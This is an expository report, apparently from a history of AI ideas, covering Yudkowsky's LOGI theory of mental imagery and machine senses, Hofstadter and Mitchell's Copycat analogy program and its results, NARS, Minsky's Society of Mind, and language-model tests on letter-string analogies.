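In LOGI, Yudkowsky asks readers to close their eyes and picture a triangular light bulb at once, without reasoning about it. He saw a glass pyramid with smooth edges. He apologized to readers who distrust introspection and said that he was offering an illustration, not evidence. He thought the whole process took less than a second, and he reconstructed it roughly like this:

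1. The mind selects shape as the relevant facet of "triangular", and ignores the colour or line width of whatever triangle comes to mind. He guessed that people had already learned from past uses of the word that shape is what counts.
2. A conflict appears, because a triangle is flat and a light bulb is solid.
3. A pyramid replaces the triangle. He guessed that the mind tries several relatives of "triangle" on the bulb at the same time and keeps the best fit.
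4. The image fills in from the top down, with high-level features such as overall shape controlling lower-level ones such as edges. The mind can therefore catch a conflict before it has worked out the details.
5. The finished pyramid has sharp glass edges that could cut someone, so the mind rounds them off.

The fifth step best shows what he wanted from imagery. The image must have kept the knowledge that bulbs are made of glass, and the process that makes people wary of real broken glass must have reacted to the imagined glass. This needed no chain of reasoning, and it took under a second, which would hardly have left time for one. He contrasted this with a program that has only bare names for "triangular" and "light bulb", with nothing inside them that could clash or combine.

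Yudkowsky called the top-down process "holonic conflict resolution", using Arthur Koestler's word for something that is both a whole and a part of a larger whole. Each layer of the image settles its own conflicts or passes them back up, and the process stops at the first result that is good enough. Many AI methods instead repeatedly adjust an entire solution in search of the best one, which he thought neurons were too slow to do.

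Pylyshyn could describe the same steps as inferences that light bulbs are solid, that the solid nearest to a triangle is a pyramid, and that glass pyramids are sharp, so the example doesn't settle the imagery debate. Yudkowsky also admitted that he could not observe how his mind had detected or resolved the first conflict. Image generators can now draw a triangular light bulb. Many of them start from random noise and refine the whole picture over dozens of steps, which is closer to the repeated adjustment that he thought was too slow for the brain.

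### Running the senses backwards

A sense needs what LOGI calls feature controllers to fill in an image from the top down. A feature detector identifies a surface as red from incoming data, while the matching controller makes an imagined surface red on instruction. Yudkowsky gave the example of imagining a red lemon. Making every point on the lemon the same shade would leave a flat red patch with no shading or texture. The instruction therefore has to go to a high-level feature, the colour of the surface, and the lower layers must compute how each point should look on a curved, dimpled fruit.

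He wanted each controller to be the inverse of a detector so that an AI could use one stored pattern both to recognize red things and to imagine them. He expected the same circuitry to do both jobs in people. This also let him explain how imagery could have evolved. Signals running down from higher layers would first have helped animals interpret what was in front of them, and imagery could have used those signals later.

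Anatomy seemed to support Yudkowsky's idea of feature controllers. In cats, about a million nerve fibres run to the visual cortex from the relay station that receives signals from the eyes, and about ten million run back. Researchers had no agreed explanation for the return fibres. Kosslyn had already suggested that similar feedback within the cortex lets people control their mental images. Yudkowsky wrote that feature controllers were compatible with the neuroscience of the day but not part of it, and that his theory required them.

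The day after Yudkowsky announced the draft, Ben Houston, a student of cognitive science and neuroscience in Ottawa, wrote to him that several papers already described the return fibres as helping to control image contrast. The fibres could serve both purposes, but their number is weak evidence for controllers if they have another function.

Later work on artificial neural networks showed that detectors can produce images without separate controllers. In 2015, engineers at Google used a network trained to recognize objects to alter a photograph repeatedly, strengthening whatever the network had detected in it, until dogs' faces and eyes spread across the picture.

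### Pictures in place of stored facts

Yudkowsky hoped that giving an AI a sense that could imagine as well as perceive would replace much of the knowledge that Lenat's team was typing into Cyc. LOGI borrows an example from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who call the general pattern of a journey Source-Path-Goal. Anyone who understands journeys can draw endless conclusions about them. For example, a traveller has already been at every earlier point on the route, and if X passes Y on the direct way from A to B, X is now further from A than Y is and closer to B. A program with a visual sense could reach these conclusions by imagining the route and looking at it, while a program that reasons from stored statements needs a rule for each.

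Yudkowsky insisted that such a sense would not be a theory of space, like one of Cyc's microtheories, written in another form. He wrote that the visual cortex "knows" nothing, but the behavior of its parts matches that of surfaces, edges and movements, much as the behavior of the bits in a processor matches arithmetic.

A programmer can build such a space before psychologists settle how human imagery works. Distances in a simulated space are real within the simulation, so its images would have the layout that Kosslyn claimed for human ones. But a version of Pylyshyn's point still applies, because a simulation contains only the behaviour that someone has built into it or that it has learned. A simulated space can show which traveller is ahead, but it can't show whether a dropped light bulb will break unless somebody has also supplied the physics of glass.

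A picture also shows only one case. An image of X passing Y on a straight road doesn't show that the conclusion holds for every direct route, or why the route has to be direct. If the road bends back towards A, the traveller in front may be the one closer to A. An AI would have to know which features of its picture it could safely generalize, and LOGI leaves that to the higher levels of concepts and thoughts.

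### Senses for a machine

Yudkowsky advised against giving an early AI human senses. Human vision is enormously complicated, and some of the complication saves cells but makes the design very hard for programmers to work with. People see sharply only near the centre of their view. LOGI reports that seeing as sharply everywhere would take 10,000 times as many cells in the visual cortex. Because sharpness varies across the view, an object's pattern on the cortex distorts wildly as the object moves, and the brain has to recognize it anyway.

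He preferred simple senses with the same resolution everywhere, each made for a small virtual world. He suggested three, in order of difficulty: one for billiard balls that obey Newton's laws, one for a Go board of 100 by 100 points (a standard board has 19 by 19), and one for program code. The worlds would need some of the difficulties of real life, including uncertainty, events that continue whether or not the AI is ready, and wholes made of parts.

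In April 2002 Goertzel asked why a young AI couldn't learn to see the internet instead, a little at a time. Yudkowsky answered that the Web had no structure such an AI could build on. He argued that the parts it could make out, mainly links and directories, were too simple to teach it much, and the rest was too complex to learn from without already understanding people. Goertzel was closer to the truth, since language models did learn from the text of the Web, though with amounts of data and computing that neither man had.

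The sense for code, or "codic cortex", was the most important of the three for a seed AI, which would have to understand its own program. In his May 2000 post, Yudkowsky wrote that human programmers read code line by line and build up an argument about what it does. Unless the program is very small, they lose track and end up reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it does. He expected an AI with a codic cortex to take in as much of the program at once as its working memory allowed and notice features at every scale. One method he suggested was to simulate each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to get a statistical picture of its behaviour.

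The codic cortex would see code but not write it. It might perceive that a program was modular or even elegant, but it would not have modularity or elegance as a goal. He also asked whether Deep Blue, Kasparov or a spreadsheet already had a sense like this, and answered no each time:

- Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated individual positions. As he understood it, the program could not notice a feature that kept recurring across the positions in its search.
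- Kasparov had an ordinary visual cortex, and had formed very powerful concepts about what he saw on the board.
- A spreadsheet represents budgets well, but it does not help anything form concepts about them.

He added that Deep Blue was not a sense, because a sense is helpless by itself and Deep Blue was not. He conceded that this did not follow by definition. His point was that a system's higher layers are never flexible when programmers write them directly.

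### Invariants, not regularities

Each of these senses would need a set of features to detect. The usual advice was to pick features that reflect regularities in the environment. Yudkowsky proposed looking for invariants, properties that stay the same while appearances change. He took the idea from Shepard's explanation of colour vision, in which three kinds of receptor are too few to tell all natural surfaces apart but enough to correct for the lighting. Without that correction, a reddish object in bluish light could look the same colour as a bluish object in reddish light, because both can send the eye the same mixture of wavelengths.

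Three receptors are enough because daylight changes in three main ways. It gets brighter and dimmer, it shifts between yellow in direct sun and blue in shade lit only by the sky, and it shifts between red and green with the height of the sun and the moisture in the air. Earlier experiments had found three matching contrasts in human colour vision. The match is impressive, but most mammals have two kinds of colour receptor and many birds have four, and they live under the same sun. Shepard's argument explains how three receptors are useful better than it explains why people have exactly three.

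LOGI applies the lesson to code through the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). A recursive program follows this definition directly. To find the fortieth number, it calls itself to find the thirty-ninth and the thirty-eighth, and each of those calls makes further calls. An iterative program starts at the beginning of the sequence and loops forward, keeping only the last two numbers. The two programs look quite different, and Yudkowsky asked what features a sense would have to extract to perceive them as "the same piece of code", just as people see a chess pawn as the same pawn when someone tilts it.

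But the programs differ in a way that matters a great deal to an AI trying to improve itself. In its simplest form, the recursive program makes more than 200 million calls to find the fortieth number, while the loop needs about forty additions. In Marr's terms, they share a computational theory but use different algorithms. If a sense showed a seed AI only that the programs were the same, the AI would miss an improvement it ought to find. The sense would also have to show the difference, as human vision shows the pawn's tilt.

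Mathematics also sets a limit, since no program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether both always give the same results. Yudkowsky did not ask for that much, and warned that a sense that worked equally well on all possible code would probably be extracting the wrong features, since human vision works only on the orderly images the world provides. But Shepard could draw on hundreds of measurements of daylight, and nobody had made a comparable survey of how ordinary programs for the same task differ. Without one, a designer has no reason to expect that a few dimensions will cover most of the variation.

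A later forum post, *Sensory modality for code*, tried to take the idea further. Its proposal was modelled on a robot soccer vision system that uses a single camera above the whole field, discards the robots' texture and keeps their positions. The post suggested replacing groups of instructions with boxes labelled with what they do, then grouping the boxes in the same way. The attempt stalled over how to write the labels, because although a program is fairly easy to shorten, it is harder to separate what it does from how it does it.

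### Whether abstract thought needs imagery

Goertzel, a mathematician by training, had a more basic objection. In the same April exchange he told Yudkowsky that when he came up with a new mathematical concept, it sometimes came without pictures, sounds or other imagery. He then had to work hard to find symbols and diagrams for it. He thought such concepts could arise from combining existing ones and drawing inferences from them, without perception.

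Yudkowsky replied that imagery was still present but was not sensory. A mathematician imagines abstract objects with abstract properties and watches how they behave. He cited an experiment in which rats learned to press one lever after two flashes or two sounds and another lever after four flashes or four sounds. When the rats got two flashes and two sounds together, they pressed the lever for four. He inferred that they kept a running count that drew on both senses but was not part of either, and suspected that abstract imagery worked at a similarly high level.

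Goertzel had already complained that Yudkowsky defined perception too broadly for anyone to tell it from cognition. Yudkowsky agreed that perception was a very broad part of the mind and thought he might add a paragraph to LOGI explaining this. His reply protects his theory but concedes much of it. LOGI had criticized theorists such as Pylyshyn for claiming, contrary to introspection, that mental imagery is purely abstract. Yudkowsky now accepted that some imagery did not depict anything, and called reasoning with propositions a simplified special case of it. He kept only the claim that the abstract layers must connect smoothly to the sensory ones below. The evidence from rats fits that claim and fits equally well with Goertzel's view that a mind can work with a number once it has one, without going back to the senses.

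People who cannot form mental images at will provide a more direct test. Francis Galton came across some of them in the 1880s, and in 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named the condition aphantasia. It affects a few per cent of people, many of whom discover only as adults that others mean "mind's eye" almost literally. They reason well, and one of them, Ed Catmull, helped invent modern computer graphics and co-founded Pixar.

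In 2010 Zeman's group described a man, known as MX, who had suddenly lost his imagery late in life. He still performed normally on standard tests of visual imagery and memory. When he tried to picture faces in a scanner, he showed less activity than other people towards the back of the brain and more at the front, which suggested he was solving the same problems by a different method.

A defender of LOGI could say that people with aphantasia have images without being aware of them. The evidence is mixed. If people imagine a pattern and then see that pattern with one eye and a different one with the other, they tend to perceive the one they imagined. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson reported in 2018 that people with aphantasia show no such bias, so they seem to lack the images themselves and not just awareness of them. But in 2025 another group found they could tell from activity in the early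 visual cortex which pattern a person with aphantasia was trying to imagine.

The defender can reply more strongly by distinguishing where things are from how they look. People with aphantasia usually do as well as others on spatial tasks. When they draw a room from memory, they leave out more objects but place the rest correctly. A sense of layout without visual detail would be enough for the journey from A to B, and for much of what Yudkowsky wanted from billiard balls and a Go board. It would not produce the glass pyramid, but someone who has never pictured anything can still work out that a triangular light bulb might have sharp edges.

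## Copycat and flexible concepts

Picturing a triangular light bulb requires adapting one concept to fit another. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could adapt its concepts in this way, and Copycat was the program that came closest to showing how. Douglas Hofstadter started the project in 1983, and Melanie Mitchell wrote the program as his doctoral student.

Copycat solves puzzles about strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, how should *ijk* change "in the same way"? Almost everyone answers *ijl*, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The rule "change the last letter to *d*" fits the example equally well, but few people like the answer it gives, *ijd*.

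In a harder puzzle, *aabc* changes to *aabd*, and the string to change is *ijkk*. Applying the first rule literally gives *ijkl*, which ignores the pair of *k*s. Many people change both *k*s and answer *ijll*, so "letter" in their rule has become "group of letters". Some go further and match *aa* at the start of the first string with *kk* at the end of the second. The *c* then corresponds to the *i*, and the second string seems to run backwards. "Last" becomes "first", "next" becomes "previous", and the answer is *hjkk*.

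Hofstadter and Mitchell (1988), in *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making*, call this kind of substitution "slippage". Slippage needs a reason, and nothing in *ijk* suggests reading it backwards, so *hjk* would be a bizarre answer to the first puzzle. They wanted a program whose concepts would slip only under pressure from the puzzle.

### How Copycat works

Copycat's concepts are in the Slipnet, a network of about 60 nodes that includes the letters, "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". Each concept has an activation level that represents its relevance to the puzzle, and it spreads some of its activation to its neighbours. A short link between two concepts makes Copycat more likely to exchange one for the other, which is called a slippage. The links change length during a run because each has a label that is itself a concept. For example, "opposite" labels the link between "left"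 and "right" and the link between "successor" and "predecessor". If Copycat finds one pair of opposites in a puzzle, "opposite" becomes active, all the links it labels shrink, and the other pairs become easier to exchange.

Hofstadter and Mitchell also gave each concept a fixed depth, a measure of how far it is from direct perception. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter *a*. Deep concepts lose activation slowly and resist slipping, because a good analogy usually keeps the essence of a situation and changes the surface details.

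The Workspace contains the puzzle, which starts as a set of separate letters. Copycat gradually adds bonds between neighbouring letters, such as "the same" for two *k*s or "successor" for *i* and *j*, and collects bonded letters into groups. It also builds bridges between items in different strings that seem to play the same role, and each bridge records the slippages it depends on.

Small programs called codelets do this work, each handling a tiny piece of it. They are kept in a pool called the Coderack, and each has an urgency. Copycat picks the next one at random, with the odds weighted by urgency, whereas Hearsay II always ran the action it rated highest. Suppose one codelet has an urgency of 10, while 90 others, all favouring a rival reading of the puzzle, have an urgency of 1 each. Hearsay II's policy would run the single codelet first, but Copycat's would have a 90% chance of running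 one of the others. No part of the program directs the rest, and Mitchell later compared it with immune systems and insect colonies.

Codelets explore by what Hofstadter and Mitchell call a parallel terraced scan, taking many quick looks and then looking harder wherever those were promising. In the string *mrrjjj*, one codelet might find that two neighbouring letters are both *r* and propose a bond. A second codelet estimates how well the bond would fit with existing ones before a third builds it. The first look takes so little computation that Copycat can try unlikely ideas as well as likely ones.

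Copycat measures its progress by a number called temperature, which is high when the Workspace contains little coherent structure and falls as more forms. Temperature controls how random the program's choices are. Suppose one object has twice the weight of another when Copycat chooses where to direct its attention. At a medium temperature, Copycat is twice as likely to pick it. The effect of temperature can be pictured as raising both weights to a power. A power of one half, for a hot Workspace, reduces the odds to about 1.4 to 1, and a power of three, for a cool one, raises them to 8 to 1.

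### The route to *wyz*

If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *xyz* change to? Copycat usually starts by matching *a* with *x*, *b* with *y* and *c* with *z*, and then tries to replace *z* with its successor. But *z* has no successor, because Copycat's alphabet does not go round in a circle. The failure sends the temperature up and draws codelets to the *z*, so structures that had seemed secure can now break. On its best runs, Copycat then does the following:

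1. It describes *z* as the last letter of the alphabet. This activates the related concept "first letter of the alphabet", which fits the *a* in *abc*.
2. It builds a bridge between *a* and *z*, letting "first letter" slip to "last letter" and "leftmost" slip to "rightmost".
3. Both slippages exchange opposites, so "opposite" becomes active and the links it labels shrink.
4. It matches *c* with *x* and reads *xyz* from right to left, so "successor" slips to "predecessor".
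5. The rule "replace the rightmost letter with its successor" becomes "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor", which gives *wyz*.

Because so much depends on chance, different runs give different answers. Mitchell ran each puzzle 1,000 times and published the results in her book *Analogy-Making as Perception* (1993). Rounded, they look like this:

| Puzzle | Most frequent answers |
|---|---|
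| *abc* → *abd*; *ijk* → ? | *ijl* 98%, *ijd* 2% |
| *aabc* → *aabd*; *ijkk* → ? | *ijll* 61%, *ijkl* 20%, *jjkk* 12%, *hjkk* 5% |
| *abc* → *abd*; *xyz* → ? | *xyd* 81%, *wyz* 11%, *yyz* 7% |

In the third puzzle, Copycat mostly fell back on the literal answer, *xyd*. But runs that reached *wyz* ended at a lower average temperature, so the rarer answer was better by the program's own measure. Hofstadter and Mitchell thought of using temperature to judge answers only after the program was working.

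Copycat's answers also differed from people's. The answer *jjkk* comes from matching the two pairs crosswise but still moving forwards through the alphabet. Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote that few people who make the crosswise match give this answer, because most also reverse the direction and answer *hjkk*. Copycat gave *jjkk* more than twice as often as *hjkk*, so one slippage did not lead to the next as reliably as it does in people.

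### Perceiving and representing

Hofstadter and two members of his research group, David Chalmers and Robert French, drew a wider lesson from this work. In 1992 they argued that building a representation of a situation is part of perceiving it, and that programmers who supply the representation ready-made have done most of the thinking themselves. One program they criticized was BACON, which rediscovered scientific laws, including Kepler's law relating the planets' distances from the sun to the time they take to orbit it. Its programmers had given it little besides those distances and times, whereas Kepler had to work out that they were the ones that mattered.

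The three argued that no separate module, even a future one, could supply such programs with representations in advance, because what belongs in a representation depends on what the thinker is doing with it. Someone comparing DNA with a zipper needs to represent its two strands, while someone comparing it with a computer program needs to represent the sequence of its bases. *Reading Assignment*, a course page on the paper, highlights the claim that perception does not attach one fixed representation to each situation.

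They also criticized the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that people make analogies by aligning two structured descriptions. Gentner and her colleagues (1998) defended the usual practice of dividing analogy into retrieving a similar case, mapping one case onto the other, and abstracting what they share. They held that mapping is the core of analogy and works the same way in every domain.

Both sides have a point. Description and mapping can be separate processes and still alternate, so a poor match could trigger a new description and another attempt at mapping. But someone still has to write the part that produces the descriptions, and Hofstadter's group thought most of the intelligence lay there. Copycat does not fully meet their standard either. It groups and describes its letters without help, but its designers chose letters as the input and excluded their shapes and sounds.

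### A tiny domain and no memory

Critics complained that Copycat works only on letter strings. Hofstadter and Mitchell called it a serious misconception to infer from this that its methods were not general. They meant "successor" to stand for any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "employed by", and a group such as *abc* to stand for a family or a workplace. They thought a small domain showed the general issues more clearly than a realistic one would.

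This is a good reason to start small, but it does not show that the methods would work on anything larger. Burns and Holyoak (1994) compared Copycat with ACME, a rival program that finds a mapping by using a network to balance many loose constraints, and saw ACME's applicability to many domains as an advantage. French applied Copycat's approach to a second domain in Tabletop, which makes analogies between objects on a café table, but he had to supply new concepts and codelets. Reviewing Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, Burns (1995) raised a similar concern, that the designer of each program has to write its codelets in advance. Many years later, Mitchell was planning a project at the Santa Fe Institute to build on Copycat's architecture and compare it with deep learning, so its generality was still an open question.

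Copycat also does not learn from experience. *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002), French's survey of the field, lists four steps that many researchers consider necessary for analogy: recognizing a relevant source, mapping it to the new case, transferring information, and learning from the result. Copycat omits recognition, because the puzzle supplies the source, and learning, because the Slipnet returns to its original state before every run. Hofstadter and Mitchell replied that adapting concepts to a new context is a kind of learning. That ability is important, but it is not learning in the usual sense, because Copycat gets no better at a puzzle by solving it repeatedly.

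In *Metacat* (1999), Hofstadter's student James Marshall tackled the problem of memory by extending Copycat to monitor its own behaviour. Metacat records the main events in each run, so it can tell when it keeps hitting the same obstacle and try something else. It also remembers its answers, compares them and can comment on how they differ, whereas Copycat could reach both *xyd* and *wyz* but could not relate them. This addressed the complaint about memory, but Metacat still relied on a hand-made stock of concepts, so it did not show how a program could form a new one.

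### What Yudkowsky took from Copycat

In his one-line summary of Copycat in 1998, Yudkowsky left out slippage, the Slipnet and the random choice of codelets, which Hofstadter and Mitchell considered central to the program. By 2002 he had drawn on more of Copycat.

LOGI cites the 1992 paper when discussing what symbols are made of, but Yudkowsky gave his own answer. In Copycat, a concept is a node surrounded by a shifting cloud of other concepts it might slip to, while in LOGI it is a pattern that can recognize things in the senses and alter mental images. By LOGI's standard, Copycat's nodes look rather like LISP tokens, since they contain only a few numbers, such as depth and activation. They have a better claim to meaning than Cyc's terms, because codelets connect "successor" to pairs of letters, but programmers wrote those codelets by hand.

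Yudkowsky took another idea from an essay in which Hofstadter described creativity as turning the "knobs" on a concept to produce variations. In the light-bulb example, something had to act as a knob that turned sharp edges into rounded ones. Yudkowsky thought the interesting question was where the knob came from, not how the mind chose it from a set. Copycat cannot show where knobs come from, because it chooses among slippages that its designers made possible.

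Yudkowsky borrowed terraced scanning more directly. In LOGI's lock game, the AI has to notice that the successful objects have similar colours without being told to look at colour. He proposed a process that uses little computation and runs constantly in the background, looking for hints of similarity, and a more intensive one that checks each hint. A false hint does little harm, so distant computers on a network could look for hints while the AI's main process verified them. He suggested the same method for finding which stored concepts apply to a scene, which he thought might be the most computationally intensive task in AI.

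His version still progresses from checks that need little computation to ones that need more, but it has no equivalent of temperature, and the checks do not compete at random. That makes it a more ordinary engineering technique than Copycat's. By the grades used earlier in this report, terraced scanning is built in, at least in the design.

### Learning "five"

LOGI uses Copycat in most detail to explain how an AI could form the concept "five". Yudkowsky asked what *hcfrb*, *yhumd* and *exbvb* have in common that *ndaxfw*, *qiqa* and *r* lack. The first three each have five letters. Copycat can count small groups because its designers gave it that ability. But an AI without a counter could not find the answer by attending only to number, because it would not yet perceive number.

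He proposed that such an AI could test for five by matching:

1. Recall a group that is already an example of five, such as five apples.
2. Pair one apple with one object in the group to be tested.
3. Repeat this, never using an apple or an object twice, until one side runs out.
4. If nothing is left over on either side, the group has five members.

The counting procedure needs correspondences between items, a rule that each item gets only one partner, and a preference for mappings that leave nothing out. Copycat uses all three to make analogies, not to count. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that they are general tools rather than tricks invented to make counting easy.

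He also liked the procedure because small changes to it produce other useful concepts. Suppose the AI tests three billiard balls. It makes three pairs and has two apples left over, so the balls fail the test for five. If it relaxes the fourth step to allow leftover apples, the balls pass, and the concept becomes "at most five". Allowing leftover objects in the tested group instead gives "at least five", and requiring them gives "more than five". LOGI swaps "at most" and "at least", but this does not affect the argument.

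If the AI leaves out the apples and compares two groups in front of it, it gets the concept "the same number as". This is simpler than "five", so Yudkowsky thought an AI would probably learn it first. He planned a series of tasks to teach the parts in order. The AI would learn that objects do not vanish and that a peg cannot fill two holes. It might then have to divide nine pegs among three rooms with four, three and two holes before trying any of them. For "five", it would have to choose correctly between two options ten times in a row, which has a one in 1,024 chance of happening by luck.

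Even then it might learn the wrong thing. If it took about the same time to process each ball, it could pass by learning to recognize "things that take about 20 milliseconds to understand". Psychologists had made a similar mistake with babies, who seemed to respond to the number of objects in a picture but were responding to the total length of the objects' outlines.

A programmer could avoid all this by writing a routine that counts billiard balls, but would have to extend it separately to count groups of balls, sounds, or the AI's own thoughts. The AI also could not adapt the routine piece by piece, as Eurisko could adapt its heuristics.

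The example explains well why a concept should have parts, but it is less convincing as an account of learning. Programmers wrote Copycat's machinery for mapping, so the program shows that mapping is useful, not that an AI could learn it. The hardest step for the AI is noticing that every right answer matches the same remembered group. It would have to try many possible relations with many possible memories. Terraced scanning could shorten that search only if some easily computed hint pointed towards the right pair, and Yudkowsky did not say what the hint would be.

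### What he left out

LOGI lists Copycat's temperature among several ideas that resemble Yudkowsky's method of building mental images, and notes that many of them usually involve annealing. Simulated annealing searches for the best overall solution by making large random changes at first and smaller ones later, on a fixed schedule. Yudkowsky's method instead stops at the first image that is good enough.

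This is a fair contrast with annealing but not with Copycat. Hofstadter and Mitchell pointed out that their temperature follows no schedule and can rise again when the program follows an unpromising path. Copycat also doesn't keep searching until it finds the best answer, and it gives *xyd* about seven times as often as the better *wyz*. However, it repeatedly builds and destroys structures, so it is still some way from the smooth flow Yudkowsky had in mind.

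He also did not use Copycat's built-in concepts, in keeping with his objections to hand-written content. He stressed that this was not a criticism of Copycat, because its designers had not set out to study how concepts form.

### Pei Wang's route

Pei Wang gave Goertzel's company a more personal link to Copycat, having begun NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) while he was Hofstadter's student. "Non-axiomatic" means that the system treats every belief about the world as open to revision.

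NARS stores beliefs such as "ravens are black" with two numbers. If *w* is the amount of evidence and *w*⁺ is the part that supports the belief, then:

- frequency = *w*⁺ / *w*
- confidence = *w* / (*w* + *k*), where *k* is a constant, usually 1

Suppose NARS has met four ravens and three were black. Its belief that ravens are black then has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If it learns of 16 more ravens, 15 of them black, the total becomes 18 out of 20, so the frequency rises to 0.9 and the confidence to about 0.95. No amount of evidence raises the confidence to 1. NARS can also make weak guesses, such as inferring from "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black" that birds are black. This inference counts as at most one piece of evidence, so its confidence cannot exceed 0.5.

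Hofstadter's influence on NARS shows mainly in how the system treats concepts and divides its time among tasks. NARS works on many tasks at once, choosing among them partly at random and giving more time to those with higher priority. Wang acknowledged that this resembles Copycat's parallel terraced scan. In NARS, a concept's meaning consists of its relations to other concepts in the system's experience. The system uses only some of these relations on any occasion, so the same concept can behave differently in different contexts. NARS keeps what it learns, whereas in Copycat such changes disappear at the end of a run.

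Wang and Yudkowsky therefore drew nearly opposite conclusions about what gives a symbol its meaning. NARS can get all its experience as sentences, and Wang thought a term could acquire meaning from its place in them. Yudkowsky's argument against LISP tokens would apply fully to NARS. Webmind's reasoning component grew out of NARS, so some of Hofstadter's influence reached running code.

### Language models and letter strings

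Letter-string puzzles later became a test for language models. Predictive Analytics World gives a typical set. In one puzzle, *axbxcx* changes to *abc*, and the solver has to change *xpxqxr* in the same way. The natural answer, *pqr*, comes from removing every *x*. When Mitchell tried puzzles like these on GPT-3 in 2020, it solved some and made odd mistakes on others.

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that a newer version of GPT-3 did better than university students on a large set of such puzzles. Holyoak had helped to create ACME, an old rival model to Copycat. Other researchers suspected that the model was relying on familiar sequences from its training text. Damian Hodel and Jevin West gave it puzzles with rearranged alphabets, and it failed even simple ones. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested people and models. They shuffled some or all of the alphabet,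 showed the new order and asked for the same kinds of change. In an alphabet that begins *x, b, m, a*, for instance, the successor of *b* is *m*. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 got worse.

Webb's group replied that the altered puzzles also required the models to keep track of positions in an unfamiliar list, which they did badly for reasons that had little to do with analogy. GPT-4 could solve the altered puzzles when the group let it write and run code. This is a reasonable defence, though people solved them without running code. In another 2024 study, Claire Stevenson and her colleagues found that children could transfer their solutions to puzzles with Greek letters and invented symbols more easily than language models could.

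The models that failed are now several generations old. Current models reason at length and routinely write and run code, so the weakness Webb's group identified should matter much less.

The models' success counts against the way Hofstadter's group built Copycat, because nobody gave the models 60 concepts or a set of codelets. It fits the group's views about representation better. A language model receives a string of symbols and picks out the features that matter without being told them, and its internal representation of a word changes with the words around it. This resembles the Slipnet, but nobody designed it as an imitation. The studies mostly scored each puzzle against one correct answer, so they measured whether a model could find and apply a rule, but Hofstadter was at least as interested in why *wyz* seems a better answer than *xyd*.

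## The society of mind, complex systems and the psynet model

In Copycat, small programs build an analogy together with no central control, but they work only on strings of letters. Marvin Minsky tried to explain a whole mind in much the same way. His book *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes the mind as a huge collection of simple parts, or agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. Goertzel also thought a mind consists of many interacting parts, and he expected them to organize themselves. His company tried to build its program, Webmind, on that idea.

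### Minsky's block-builder

Minsky's best-known example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent named Builder activates three others: Begin picks a spot for the tower, Add puts another block on it, and End checks whether it is high enough. Add uses Find to locate a block, Get to pick it up and Put to place it on the tower, and these rely on agents for seeing, grasping, moving the hand and letting go.

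Minsky's Builder can build towers, but all it does itself is turn other agents on and off. The skill lies in the connections between them. Minsky used the word "agency" for a group of agents considered by what they achieve together, so Builder is an agency when viewed from the outside and an agent when viewed from the inside.

Agents can also conflict. Suppose that Builder and Wrecker, which knocks towers down, both serve an agent called Play, and that Play competes with Eat and Sleep. Minsky proposed that the longer an agent's helpers stay in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals. If Builder and Wrecker stay in conflict, Play weakens and the child goes off to eat, without any part of the mind having to understand the conflict.

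Minsky's theory of memory uses K-lines, short for "knowledge-lines". When someone solves a problem, a K-line attaches to the agents that were active at the time. Turning the K-line on later reactivates those agents and puts the mind partly back into its earlier state. Minsky borrowed a comparison from his student Kenneth Haase, who later wrote Cyrano. Someone smears his hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle, so every tool he uses gets a red mark. Next time, he can pick out the red tools. A K-line similarly stores a way to bring back whatever helped to find the solution, not a description of the solution. Minsky thought that K-lines should attach mainly to agents at a middle level of detail, so that a memory of flying a kite would help with today's kite without making it look like the old one.

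In 1974 Minsky proposed frames, the kind of record that Lenat's programs later used. Each frame represents a familiar kind of situation and has slots with default contents. The frame for a child's birthday party has slots for guests, presents and a cake, and people assume the usual contents until they see something different.

Minsky also imagined dividing a brain into two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain senses and acts on only the A-brain. The B-brain might interrupt the A-brain when it keeps repeating itself, or push it towards a broader view when it gets lost in detail. It could do this without knowing anything about the A-brain's task, because repetition looks much the same in any task.

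The book consists of about 270 one-page essays, and it leaves most of these agents for somebody else to program.

### What Goertzel took and what he added

In April 2001 Goertzel named Minsky among the people who had seen the mind as a network of cooperating agents. That view is the part of his theory he shared with Minsky. He mentioned neither K-lines nor the B-brain in his account. The account includes agents that try to recognize the mind as a whole, but by this report's standards they only resemble a B-brain.

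Goertzel thought that Charles Peirce, a nineteenth-century American philosopher, had perhaps influenced him more than any other thinker. Peirce had declared that there is only one law of mind, that "ideas tend to spread continuously" and affect certain related ideas. As they spread, they lose intensity and become more general. Goertzel restated this in modern terms, describing memory as a network in which each stored idea keeps acting on the ideas linked to it. In *The Hidden Pattern*, Goertzel (2006) recalled that Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had influenced him before Peirce did.

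Goertzel said he differed from Minsky mainly because of complex-systems science, the study of how large-scale order arises from many interacting parts. He was interested in the particular structures that emerge when certain kinds of agent interact. Minsky distrusted words such as "holistic", which he thought people used to cover up what they couldn't explain. He gave the example of a box that holds a mouse. No single board keeps the mouse in, but together the boards block every way out, and to him that was a complete explanation. Goertzel did not think emergence was mysterious either. He accepted that anyone with enough time and patience could explain a human body in terms of its cells, and said only that it was much easier to talk about the body. But he wanted the parts of a mind to create one another and arrange themselves, which the boards of a box don't do.

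*From Complexity to Creativity* (Goertzel, 1997) described two of his sources on systems of this kind. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, for a system whose parts keep producing the network of relationships that connects them. Their standard example was a living organism, which uses up energy and replaces its materials but preserves its structure. George Kampis, who had a background in chemistry, described systems whose components transform one another and combine into larger components, much as molecules do. Kampis believed that a computer could not fully reproduce such a system. Goertzel disagreed and designed a more exact version that a computer could run.

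### Pattern as a short cut

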